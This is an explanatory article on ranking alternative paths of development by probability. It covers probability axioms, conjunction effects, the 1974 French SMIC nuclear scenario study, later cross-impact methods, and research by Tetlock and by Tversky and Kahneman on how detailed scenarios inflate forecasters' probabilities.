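# Weighing alternative paths of development and ranking outcomes by likelihood

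## What it means to weigh one path against another

Weighing alternative paths of development means judging how likely each of several possible futures is compared with the others. This kind of forecasting developed alongside scenario planning, which Herman Kahn pioneered for the United States military at the RAND Corporation and which the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought into business in the early 1970s. Scenario planners describe a handful of possible futures, and they have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to them. Doing so is difficult partly because a country's energy supply or a new technology will develop only once, so forecasters lack the long series of similar forecasts they have for rain.

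### Paths, scenarios and end results

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, written to be compared with others. A path is a sequence of developments from the present to some later state, and the end result is that later state. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines scenarios and pathways similarly in its glossary. It defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. It defines a pathway as the evolution of natural or human systems over time towards a future state.

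Two different paths can lead to the same result. In the IPCC's vocabulary, a non-overshoot pathway stays below a given level of warming throughout the century, while an overshoot pathway exceeds that level, typically for a decade or more, and comes back down before 2100. Someone who cares only about the temperature in 2100 can treat the two as one future, but they are different for someone who has to farm through the hotter decades of an overshoot.

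The distinction matters as soon as numbers come in. Suppose an analyst considers four paths:

| Path | Probability | End result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | X |
| B | 25% | Y |
| C | 25% | Y |
| D | 20% | Z |

Path A is the modal path, the single path with the highest probability, but Y is the most likely end result. An end result's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, so P(Y) = P(B) + P(C) = 50%, compared with 30% for X and 20% for Z. A government that prepared only for the end result of the most likely path would prepare for X instead of Y, and would have a 70% chance of being wrong.

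The most likely path also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose path A is split into two versions, one led by private firms and one led by the state, each with a probability of 15%. B and C then tie for first place, and both versions of A rank below D. The split changes which path ranks first but not the probability of any end result, so X stays at 30%.

### Dividing up the possibilities

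The addition in the example rests on the axioms that Kolmogorov published in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), they require that no probability is negative, that the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. These rules also apply outside games of chance. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) applies them to a man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed.

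For their probabilities to add up correctly, the paths must form a partition, which means that they do not overlap and that together they cover every possible future. If B is "gas stays expensive" and C is "the state subsidises reactors", each with a probability of 25%, both can happen, and adding their probabilities counts the futures with both features twice. If those futures have a probability of 10%, the chance of B or C is 40% rather than 50%.

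Gaps are harder to deal with, because nobody can list every future. The usual remedy is to add a class for "none of these". Suppose the analyst gives it 10% and shrinks the other four in proportion, so that A falls to 27%, B and C to 22.5% each, and D to 18%. The probability of Y then becomes a range, from 45% to 55%, because any share of that 10% may also end at Y.

Risk analysts met the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and extended the definition to deal with completeness. Two decades later, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) observed that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem, which they thought conceptually awkward but no trouble in practice. That may be right for a total risk, which adds everything up, but the differences matter more when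 ranking single paths, as the splitting of path A showed. Unpacking (splitting a broad possibility into named parts) also tends to raise the total probability that people give it.

### Why detail lowers probability

A path usually has several steps, so its probability is a joint probability, the probability that several events all happen. To work it out one needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of one event given another is

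P(S₂ | S₁) = P(S₁ and S₂) / P(S₁),

provided that P(S₁) is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule for a path of two steps: P(S₁ and S₂) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁).

Suppose a government has a 60% chance of approving a new type of reactor, and utilities have a 50% chance of building it if it is approved. Path A, in which both happen, has a probability of 30%. If the analyst adds that the first plants open on schedule, and this has a 40% chance once the plants are approved and built, the longer path has a probability of 12%. Each added detail multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so the total cannot rise. It stays the same only when the detail is certain given everything before it.

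The probability of a two-step path is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. Using the second step's standalone probability instead can cause a large error. Two steps that each have a 50% chance on their own have a joint probability of 25% if they are independent, 50% if the second always happens when the first does, and zero if they rule each other out.

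People readily break the rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked another group about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth place, so the second number cannot be smaller. Yet the median estimate was 13.4 for "-ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth place. Words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily, and the respondents judged by ease of recall. A vivid account of the future can mislead in the same way. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* warns that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible even as it becomes less probable.

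The rule compares a path with a shorter version of itself, so a detailed path may still be more probable than a different, vaguer one. But when one scenario runs to twenty steps and another to a single sentence, their ranking partly reflects how much detail each one includes.

### Rankings, ratios and absolute probabilities

How an analyst reports a judgment about the four paths affects what a reader can do with it. A bare ranking puts A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. That order fits both the original figures of 30, 25, 25 and 20% and a set of 90, 4, 4 and 2%, but X is the most likely end result only with the second set. So a ranking of paths does not determine the ranking of end results, even when the list is complete and everyone knows where each path leads.

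Relative probabilities, which give how many times likelier one path is than another, are enough to compare the paths on the list. In the original example the ratios are 6 : 5 : 5 : 4, so the ratio of Y to X is 10 : 6. If the list turns out to be incomplete, the ratios stay the same as long as adding the new class reduces the other probabilities in proportion. But ratios don't give the total probability of the listed paths. If the four paths together have a probability of only 20%, the same ratios give A just 6%.

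Absolute probabilities are the hardest to defend. Ratios may be enough to choose between two equally costly precautions against equally bad outcomes, but whether either precaution is worth its cost depends on the absolute probabilities. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis draws a related distinction between qualitative assessments, which give adjectives ("small") or comparisons ("bigger than" some other risk), and quantitative ones, which give a probability distribution over outcomes.

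### What a probability means for something that happens once

The axioms fix how probabilities must fit together, but they don't specify where the 30% for path A comes from or what it measures. Philosophers interpret probability in several ways, and the three most relevant here are as a long-run frequency, a physical tendency or a degree of belief.

On the frequency reading, the probability of heads is the share of heads in a series of tosses. This definition works poorly for single events. If a coin is tossed exactly once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and if it is never tossed, it has no frequency. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite series, accepted this limit and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". He would presumably have held the same about a single path of national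 development. A forecaster can try to get around this by using the frequency in a class of similar past cases, but one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. This is known as the reference class problem.

Karl Popper wanted to explain what it means to give a probability to a single event in quantum mechanics, such as a one-half probability that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. He proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. At first he meant a tendency to produce a certain frequency over a long run of repetitions, but he later treated propensities as properties of the whole physical situation on a particular occasion. On the later view, "path A has a probability of 30%" means that the world as it now stands has a tendency of that strength to go down path A, which at least makes sense for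 an event that happens only once. But Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test such statements, and Christopher Hitchcock objects that calling the property a "propensity" does little to indicate what it is. Physics gives the probability that a radium atom will decay, but no comparable theory exists for a country's energy policy.

In the third reading, the 30% is someone's degree of confidence, given what that person knows. This reading applies easily to single events, and two people who know different things may assign different probabilities to the same path without either having miscalculated. Most probabilities for paths of development are easiest to understand this way.

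### Bets and coherence

Bruno de Finetti defined a degree of belief in terms of bets. A person's probability for an event is the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A forecaster who gives path A a 30% probability regards 30 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A happens.

Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell tickets on B and C at 25 cents each and on Y at 40 cents, although Y happens exactly when one of them does. A bookmaker sells her the tickets on B and C for a total of 50 cents and buys a ticket on Y from her for 40. If B or C happens, she collects a dollar on that ticket and pays out a dollar on Y. If neither happens, no ticket pays. She loses 10 cents in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book,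 and de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when nobody can make one against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that betting prices which break the axioms always allow a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that prices which obey the axioms do not, as long as the number of bets is finite. Philosophers disagree about how much this shows about rational belief. A person can decline to bet, and the same incoherent prices that guarantee a loss would guarantee a gain if the bookmaker took the other side, so the threat of losing money cannot be the whole argument. Some events would also make the winnings useless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a wager that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Many philosophers therefore speak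 of the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

Coherence is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the four paths probabilities of 30, 25, 25 and 20% is coherent, and so is one who gives them 1, 1, 1 and 97%. Choosing between the two requires evidence about the paths, or a record of past forecasts that shows calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur.

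### Possible, plausible and probable

Many scenario writers avoid numbers and claim only that their scenarios are plausible. In futures research, plausible is one of four classes of future that Norman Henchey distinguished in 1978, along with possible, probable and preferable. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew the classes as a widening cone in 1994. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) explains each class with a verb. A possible future, such as one with warp drive, "might" happen, perhaps with knowledge that nobody has yet. A plausible future "could" happen, given the current understanding of physical laws and social processes. A probable future is "likely to" happen, usually because current trends point that way. Preferable futures are those that people think "should" happen, and they can lie anywhere in the cone.

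Voros nests the classes, so every probable future is also plausible and every plausible future is also possible. He regards the classes as subjective judgments that people make in the present and revise later. The Apollo 11 Moon landing went through most of the classes, starting with preposterous, before it happened.

Plausibility is a threshold. Two scenarios can both pass it even if one is a hundred times more likely than the other, so a list of four plausible scenarios gives no reason to assign 25% to each. Voros suggests that the "projected" future, in which present trends continue, could count as the most probable of all. Even if it is, its probability may still be below half, like A's 30%.

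In a comment on Voros's page, John Verdon rejected the category of the probable as misleading. He argued that probability requires knowing the range of outcomes in advance, as with a six-sided die, and that consultants who give managers probabilities for the future are making them up. His objection is strong if probabilities are understood as frequencies. Someone who treats them as degrees of belief can reply that a "none of these" class covers the outcomes nobody has thought of, though they will have little basis for deciding how much probability to give it.

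## A French ranking of nuclear energy scenarios to the year 2000

In 1974 a working group from France's atomic energy commission (CEA) and its state electricity company (EDF) set out to rank 64 possible futures for nuclear power in Western Europe. Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux (1975), in *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000*, describe how the group asked 18 experts for probabilities, used a computer to correct each expert's answers so that they obeyed the axioms of probability, and assigned each scenario a probability. The method, SMIC 74, is a form of cross-impact analysis, which builds scenarios from judgments of how each event affects the others.

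### From a card game to a computer program

Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, trace cross-impact methods back to *Future*, a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described an uncertain event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. Many later methods amount to a computer playing this game thousands of times. Such simulations are poor at estimating the probability of a rare combination of events, because it occurs in very few runs.

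Gordon's method expressed each influence as a coefficient between −10 and +10, and other researchers proposed formulas for turning the coefficients into revised probabilities. Duperrin and colleagues complained that each formula gave a different result on the same example, and that the revised probabilities could still break the rules of probability. Norman Dalkey had replaced the coefficients with conditional probabilities, which Duperrin and colleagues considered progress but not a solution. BASICS, a program from the Battelle Memorial Institute, also computes scenario probabilities, but from impact scores on an abstract scale with no strict probabilistic meaning.

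### Six events and 64 combinations

The French group began by drawing up a list of 65 variables with the help of about twenty engineers from EDF and the CEA. It recorded in a square table which variables directly influence which others, and a program called MICMAC then ranked each variable by the number of feedback loops that run through it. Public sensitivity to the environment came first and the thermal insulation of buildings last. Political protest ranked eighth by its direct links but fell to 29th in MICMAC's ranking, while several energy technologies rose. Since technicians had filled in the table, Duperrin and colleagues wondered whether it showed how decision-makers think.

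The group used this list to choose six events. They defined an event as a variable with a threshold, so that by 2000 it would either have happened or not.

| Digit | Event | What counts as happening in Western Europe by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong nuclear | Nuclear energy use of at least 5 tonnes of coal equivalent per person per year |
| 2 | High income | Average growth in income per head above 3.5% a year |
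| 3 | United Europe | One currency, one defence system and a federal or confederal government for at least the nine members of the European Community |
| 4 | Quality before growth | Governments and the main economic actors put quality of life ahead of growth |
| 5 | Strict nuclear laws | New nuclear plants are possible only underground or far out at sea |
| 6 | New energy sources | Solar, geothermal and similar sources supply at least 5% of all energy |

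Some of these thresholds were high. Five tonnes of coal equivalent was the average Western European's total energy use in 1973.

Six events that can each happen or not give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A string of six digits represents each combination, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so 110000 is a Europe with strong nuclear power and high incomes but none of the other four events. The combinations form a partition and are equally detailed, which makes them fair to compare. However, the classes are coarse, since a Europe with no reactors and a Europe just short of 5 tonnes per person both get a 0 for the first event.

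A SMIC scenario describes an end result rather than a path, because the method ignores the order of events. Europe can end in the same scenario whether it passes strict laws after a reactor accident or without one. Duperrin and colleagues admitted that most social and economic systems depend on order, but they saw no way for experts to supply that information. By their count, fully describing ten events takes 5,120 parameters without order and about 10 million with it.

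### How an expert's answers contradict one another

Each expert gave 66 probabilities. Six were for the single events, 30 were for each event given that another had happened, and 30 were for each event given that another had not happened. These answers cannot vary freely, because for any two events i and j

P(i) = P(i | j) × P(j) + P(i | not j) × P(not j).

The probability of an event is therefore a weighted average of its two conditional probabilities and has to lie between them.

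One expert, whose answers the study prints in full, gave strict nuclear laws a probability of 70%. But the same expert put the probability at 10% if Europe united and 30% if it did not, so the overall probability must be between 10% and 30%. With the 40% that this expert gave to a united Europe, it comes to 22%.

Duperrin and colleagues thought that conditional probabilities caused most of the trouble. When people are asked how likely it is to be raining if they see an open umbrella, they tend to answer how likely they are to see an open umbrella if it is raining. Unspoken assumptions about timing cause similar confusion. An expert may believe that an ecological disaster would prompt a strict law, and also that a strict law would make a disaster less likely. Each belief is reasonable for one order of events. But they conflict in a method that ignores order, because if a disaster makes the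 law more probable, then learning that the law exists must make a disaster more probable too.

Forecasters who multiply probabilities along a chain of steps have this problem less often, because they need only one conditional probability per step. However, this method gives them the probability of only a single path.

### A worked example with two events

Suppose an expert gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A | B) = 0.8. These three numbers determine the probability of all four scenarios:

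- A and B: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- A without B: 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18
- B without A: 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08
- neither: 1 − 0.32 − 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.42

"Neither" ranks first, although A has a probability of 0.5 and B has a probability of 0.4. The remaining conditional probability, P(A | not B), is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3.

If the expert says 0.5 for P(A | not B), the answers contradict each other, because A would then have a probability of 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.62 rather than 0.5. The analyst has to change one of the answers, and the ranking depends on which. Discarding the 0.5 for P(A | not B) gives the four probabilities above, with "neither" in first place. Keeping it and letting P(A) rise to 0.62 gives 0.32 for A and B, 0.30 for A without B, 0.08 for B without A and 0.30 for neither, which puts "A and B" first.

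### Finding the nearest coherent set

SMIC 74 allows all of the answers to move. Duperrin and colleagues assumed that behind an expert's contradictory answers lies a coherent overall opinion that the expert has never put into words, and they looked for the 64 scenario probabilities that come closest to expressing it. For every pair of events, the expert's answers imply a probability that both happen, P(i | j) × P(j), and a probability that i happens without j, P(i | not j) × P(not j). Any set of scenario probabilities implies such figures as well. With an asterisk for the figures that come from the scenarios, the computer minimises

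Σ [P(i | j) P(j) − P\*(i and j)]² + Σ [P(i | not j) P(not j) − P\*(i and not j)]²,

where the sums run over the pairs of events. The scenario probabilities may not be negative and have to add up to 1. Adding them up in the right groups then gives corrected probabilities for the single events and for the conditional ones, and these are coherent automatically.

For the expert who gave strict nuclear laws a 70% probability, the correction lowered the figure to 54%. It raised the probability of such laws from 10% to 54% in a united Europe, and from 30% to 55% in a divided one. The expert had considered strict laws three times as likely if Europe stayed divided, but the correction removed almost all of that difference. Only the expert could have said whether this was closer to their unstated opinion than, say, an overall figure of 22%.

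After the correction, only 15 of the 64 scenarios had a probability above zero for this expert. "Ecological France" (000111) ranked first with 12.1%, followed by strict laws alone (000010) with 11.3%, "united nuclear Europe" (111000) with 9.1% and "nuclear at any price" (100000) with 8.8%. The first five had a combined probability of about 50%. The lead of 0.8 percentage points is small given that the correction moved one of the inputs by 16 points, and the study also notes that the top probabilities are close together.

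Duperrin and colleagues also calculated how a change in the probability of one event would affect the others, so that decision-makers could see where to intervene. By their reading, if the probability of strict laws doubled, this expert's probability for quality before growth would rise by about 160% and that for strong nuclear power would fall by about 140%. No probability can fall by more than 100%, so the figures can hold only for small changes. They are also a risky guide to action because they rest on conditional probabilities. An event may be more probable given another without being caused by it, and Duperrin and colleagues warn that experts often confuse the two.

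### The experts' ranking and what had happened by 2000

Averaged over the 18 experts, six scenarios had a probability above 4%:

| Scenario | Description | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 110000 | Nuclear success and prosperity in a divided Europe | 9.8% |
| 111000 | Nuclear success and prosperity in a united Europe | 7.1% |
| 100000 | Nuclear success without prosperity | 5.2% |
| 000111 | Ecological France | 5.2% |
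| 111111 | "Utopos", in which all six events happen | 4.5% |
| 001111 | Ecological Europe | 4.3% |

The most likely scenario had less than one chance in ten, and the six together had 36%. The experts also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Two experts gave "Utopos" 17% and another gave it 30%, and these three accounted for about four fifths of its total. The scenario 110111 averaged only 2.5%, but one expert gave it 24%. Duperrin and colleagues were uneasy about combining the experts' answers. They provisionally advised leaving the raw answers unmerged and looking for groups of experts who think alike.

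By 2000 Western Europe had missed most of the thresholds. Even France, which relied on nuclear power more than any of its neighbours, used far less than 5 tonnes of coal equivalent of nuclear energy per person. Income per head had grown by roughly 2% a year since the mid-1970s. Eleven countries had launched the euro in 1999, but Britain and Denmark, both members of the original nine, had stayed out. The European Union had neither a single defence system nor a federal government. Solar, geothermal and wind power together supplied well under 5% of energy. Austria and Italy had turned away from nuclear power, but there was no general ban on building reactors above ground. Most people would probably say that quality of life had not come to take priority over growth, but this is a matter of opinion because that event has no numerical threshold.

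The closest match is therefore 000000, the scenario in which none of the six events happens. Its average probability was 2.1%, only slightly higher than the 1.6% that someone who knew nothing would have given it by treating all 64 scenarios as equally likely. Nearly all of the 2.1% comes from two experts, whose probabilities were 13% and 24%. The probabilities from the other sixteen add up to about one percentage point, so for most of them the corrected probability was practically zero.

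A forecaster who gives 2% to something that then happens may just have been unlucky, but bad luck can't explain a forecast of zero. It is not clear that the experts were to blame for the zeros, though, because the computer produced them. The questionnaire did not include a question about how likely it was that none of the six events would happen.

### Many distributions fit the same answers

In 1976, critics writing in the journal *Futures* raised a more basic problem with SMIC 74. Even coherent judgments about single events and pairs of events do not determine the probabilities of whole scenarios.

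Three events are enough to show this. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5 and any two have a 0.25 chance of both happening. If all three are independent, each of the eight scenarios has a probability of 0.125. But the same probabilities also fit a case in which either none or exactly two of the events happen, with 0.25 for each of the four possible scenarios, so that all three never happen together. They also fit a case in which either exactly one event happens or all three do, again with 0.25 for each scenario, so that "all three" ties for first place. Even if an expert answered every question about single events and pairs, his answers would not show which of these cases he had in mind.

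The gap between the number of equations and the number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of events. For six events, complete and coherent answers fix six single probabilities and fifteen probabilities for pairs, and the scenario probabilities must sum to 1, which gives 22 equations for 64 unknowns. A scenario that SMIC 74 gave zero probability, such as 000000 for many of the experts, might have a positive probability in another distribution that fits the same answers equally well.

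This uncertainty mattered in practice because planners used the ranking to decide which futures to study. The consulting firm SEMA, which Godet had joined, applied the method to the market for offshore oil equipment up to 1990. *Prospective et aide à la décision* (2009), a SEMA brochure archived decades after the work it describes, sets out the procedure. SEMA defined six hypotheses, including continued American leadership, solidarity among the oil exporters in OPEC and strong growth in offshore activity, and surveyed several dozen experts. The combination of all six had the highest average probability and became the reference scenario. SEMA chose two contrasting scenarios from the combinations that experts often named and that had a significant average probability. In one, OPEC has broken up and the other five hypotheses hold. In the other, OPEC stays united, American leadership and the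 large oil companies decline, and offshore activity does not grow strongly.

SEMA worked out a path from the present for only these three of the 64 combinations, and forecast the demand for drilling equipment and platforms in each. If another distribution fitted the experts' answers just as well but ranked a different combination first, the study could have centred on that combination instead.

### Calculating bounds

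One response is to calculate how far the answer could vary instead of looking for a single distribution. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) do this in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* for safety-critical systems, where regulators want to be sure that an estimate does not understate the risk.

They measure the link between two events by the ratio P(A | B) / P(A), which is how many times more likely A becomes when B is known to happen. In the two-event example, it is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The ratio is the same in both directions, since P(B | A) / P(B) = 0.64 / 0.4 = 1.6. An expert therefore gives only one ratio for a pair of events such as a disaster and a strict law, which halves the number of questions and keeps him from contradicting himself by imagining the two in a different order each time.

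Experts may answer with ranges instead of exact figures. Each range constrains the scenario probabilities, and a computer finds the highest and lowest total risk among the distributions that satisfy all the constraints. Analysts can regard the system as safe if the highest total is tolerable and as unsafe if the lowest is not. Otherwise they need more information. The analysis must include every scenario, because each omission removes part of the risk from the total. To avoid contradictions, Salo and colleagues recommend checking each new answer as it comes in and telling the expert which values are still compatible with the earlier answers.

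Salo and colleagues illustrate the method with a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine factors, such as earthquakes, the flow of water and the decay of the concrete barriers, have two or three possible outcomes each, which makes 2⁷ × 3² = 1,152 scenarios. Each scenario has an estimated probability that the radiation dose to humans exceeds a safety limit. They took most of their inputs from an earlier model of the site instead of questioning experts afresh, and they stress that the results are not evidence about the repository's actual safety.

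The upper bound on the chance of exceeding the limit was 0.576 when the researchers used only the probabilities of single outcomes. Adding ranges for the links between factors that the model connects directly lowered it only to 0.571. These ranges were often wide. For example, a major earthquake made fast decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7.0 times more likely. Nearly all of the improvement came from assuming that six of the factors were almost independent of one another, with ratios between 0.995 and 1.005, which lowered the bound to 0.427.

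Bounds show how much the answers leave open, but they may not produce a ranking. In the three-event example, the probability of each of the eight scenarios can be anything from 0 to 0.25, so no scenario can be ranked above another. This is a bigger problem for a planner who has to choose three scenarios to write up than for a regulator who cares about the total risk.

### Choosing one distribution anyway

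Roponen and Salo return to a single distribution. They use the same ratio, which they call a cross-impact multiplier, and accept that experts will contradict themselves. Even the harmless-looking multipliers they invented for an imaginary island gave joint probabilities that added up to 1.014 instead of 1.

Like SMIC 74, their method finds the least-squares fit to the experts' answers, but it keeps the probabilities of single outcomes as the experts gave them and adjusts only the multipliers. In the two-event example, this corresponds to leaving P(A) at 0.5. The choice is easy to defend if experts are surer of single probabilities than of conditional ones, as Duperrin and colleagues also believed, although SMIC 74 corrected one outcome's probability from 70% to 54%.

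The computer adds the factors one at a time. At each step it calculates the probabilities of the new factor's outcomes given every relevant combination of the earlier ones, which keeps the calculation small enough for a laptop. Factors added earlier probably have more influence on the result, which is a drawback. Many distributions may still fit equally well, and the program selects one by starting its search from equal probabilities, which tends to produce a result close to uniform. Roponen and Salo consider this appropriate where experts have said nothing about a link, although it is a convention rather than something the experts told them.

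Their case study is about 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces up to 2035. Experts on military logistics and 3D printing settled on 11 factors, such as the cost of printing, the growth of the industry and the use of printed spare parts, each with three outcomes. That gives 3¹¹ = 177,147 scenarios, but at most 495 multipliers. The experts rated the links from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted the ratings into multipliers from one third to three. The experts could also reduce the number of unknowns by declaring that two factors carried no information about each other once certain others were known.

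The calculation gave a 41% probability that printed spare parts will play no major role in either peace or crisis. They had practically no chance of becoming significant if the forces used 3D printing only for individual items or had very little access to the digital models. Roponen and Salo concluded that the forces should start building a library of models early if they want to print spare parts at all. That advice depends on a strong link between factors and would hold if the ranking changed slightly.

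Seven of the factors are outside the forces' control. Their most probable combination, in which each takes its middle outcome, has a probability of 8.62%, which Roponen and Salo call quite high for one combination among 2,187. If the seven factors were independent, the experts' probabilities for the individual outcomes would give it only 1.2%. The sevenfold difference comes from the links between the factors, the part of the experts' answers that the method can adjust.

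### Ranking without ratios

Other methods avoid probabilities. In cross-impact balances, a method by Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, experts rate how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each other outcome, on a scale from −3 to 3. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the rest of the scenario favours no other outcome more than the one it includes. This test sorts scenarios into consistent and inconsistent ones, but a consistent scenario is not necessarily probable. The test can also be very strict. Salo and colleagues cite an example in which only 3 of 324 scenarios pass, and they construct tables of ratings for which none do.

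The Lockwood Analytical Method for Prediction (LAMP), which Jonathan Lockwood developed for intelligence analysts, produces a full ranking. The analyst lists the possible futures, compares every pair, gives one vote to whichever future seems more likely, and ranks the futures by their votes. Ranking n futures takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the four scenarios in the two-event example need 6 and the 64 French scenarios would need 2,016.

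In the two-event example, "neither" would get three votes, "A and B" two, "A without B" one and "B without A" none. The votes rank the scenarios correctly but do not give their probabilities. "Neither" is 1.3 times as likely as "A and B", not 1.5 times, which is the ratio of their votes, and "B without A" has an 8% chance despite getting no votes. Like any ranking without probabilities, the votes also do not show which end result is most likely. Comparing pairs yields ratios only if the experts also say how many times more likely one future is than the other. Researchers later applied pairwise comparison to ranges of carbon emissions.

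LAMP requires less work from an analyst than SMIC 74 because it uses no conditional probabilities and so needs no computer to correct them. An analyst can still make contradictory judgments, such as that X is more likely than Y, Y more likely than Z, and Z more likely than X. No set of probabilities can satisfy all three. Each outcome gets one vote from these comparisons, so the contradiction looks like a tie in the final count.

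## How imagining detailed futures changes experts' probabilities

The French experts of the 1970s judged events described in one line. Scenario consultants usually ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and to tell a full story of how the world could reach each one. They claim that this reduces overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the technique on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After imagining the futures in detail, the experts gave them probabilities that added up to more than 1.

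### The exercises on Canada and Japan

Tetlock's exercises, which Bryan Caplan summarised on Econlib (2006), covered the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The participants included specialists on each country and "dilettantes", Tetlock's name for well-informed people judging a country outside their field. They gave probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive futures that covered every possibility, worked through stories of how these futures might come about, and then judged the probabilities again. The probabilities added up to about 1 before the exercise and well over 1 after it.

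Suppose a specialist starts with 80% for a united Canada, 15% for the departure of Quebec alone and 5% for a wider break-up. She then works out how Quebec might leave and how other provinces might follow, and raises her probability for Quebec leaving alone to 40% and for a wider break-up to 25%. But she lowers her probability for a united Canada only to 75%, so the total is now 140%. Imagining each outcome in detail has made it seem more likely to her without making the others seem correspondingly less likely.

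A total probability above 1 is a mistake whatever happens, but the fact that Canada has stayed together does not by itself show that the experts were wrong to take a break-up seriously. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4%.

Tetlock also compared "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that the foxes consistently forecast better than the hedgehogs, who predicted too much change. But the scenario exercises inflated the foxes' probabilities more, because they found it easier to believe several incompatible stories at once and gave too much probability to too many of them.

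The same flexibility helped the foxes in other tests. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprising result, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But a surprising result is evidence, unlike a story that a forecaster has just made up, which can at most remind her of something she already knew and had failed to consider.

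### When a story seems likelier than its ending

Adding a single cause can be enough to produce the effect, even without a long exercise. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

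The forecasters also judged a fall in American oil consumption, and 245 students in Canada had judged a flood a few months earlier:

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and diplomatic break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
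| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it here to the link between cause and effect. People naturally judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that probability is high. This raises their estimate of the chance that both happen, even though an invasion is itself unlikely. The smaller effect for oil fits this account, because people already think of a price rise when they consider a large fall in consumption.

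This helps to explain why scenarios can be persuasive. By adding a motive or a trigger, a planner shows readers how the outcome could come about, which removes their main reason for doubting it. Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios favour outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A single story can't convincingly cover all the ways a plan might fail.

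### Whether respondents misunderstood the question

Some critics think the respondents answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. A person who sees "a diplomatic break" next to "an invasion and a diplomatic break" may take the first to mean a break without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one of the statements. For the same reason, no individual forecaster contradicted himself, and the error shows up only when the two groups are compared.

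A respondent might also read "invasion and break" as "break, given an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman tested for this kind of misreading by asking students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students wrongly gave the second group a higher figure, putting it at 45% on average. Other students, asked directly for the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. The gap suggests that the students who made the error were not simply answering the conditional question, although that question may have influenced them.

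People may also take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "easy to imagine". To test this, researchers have asked people to bet real money on future events instead of rating their probability, and many still prefer to bet on a combination of events over one of those events alone.

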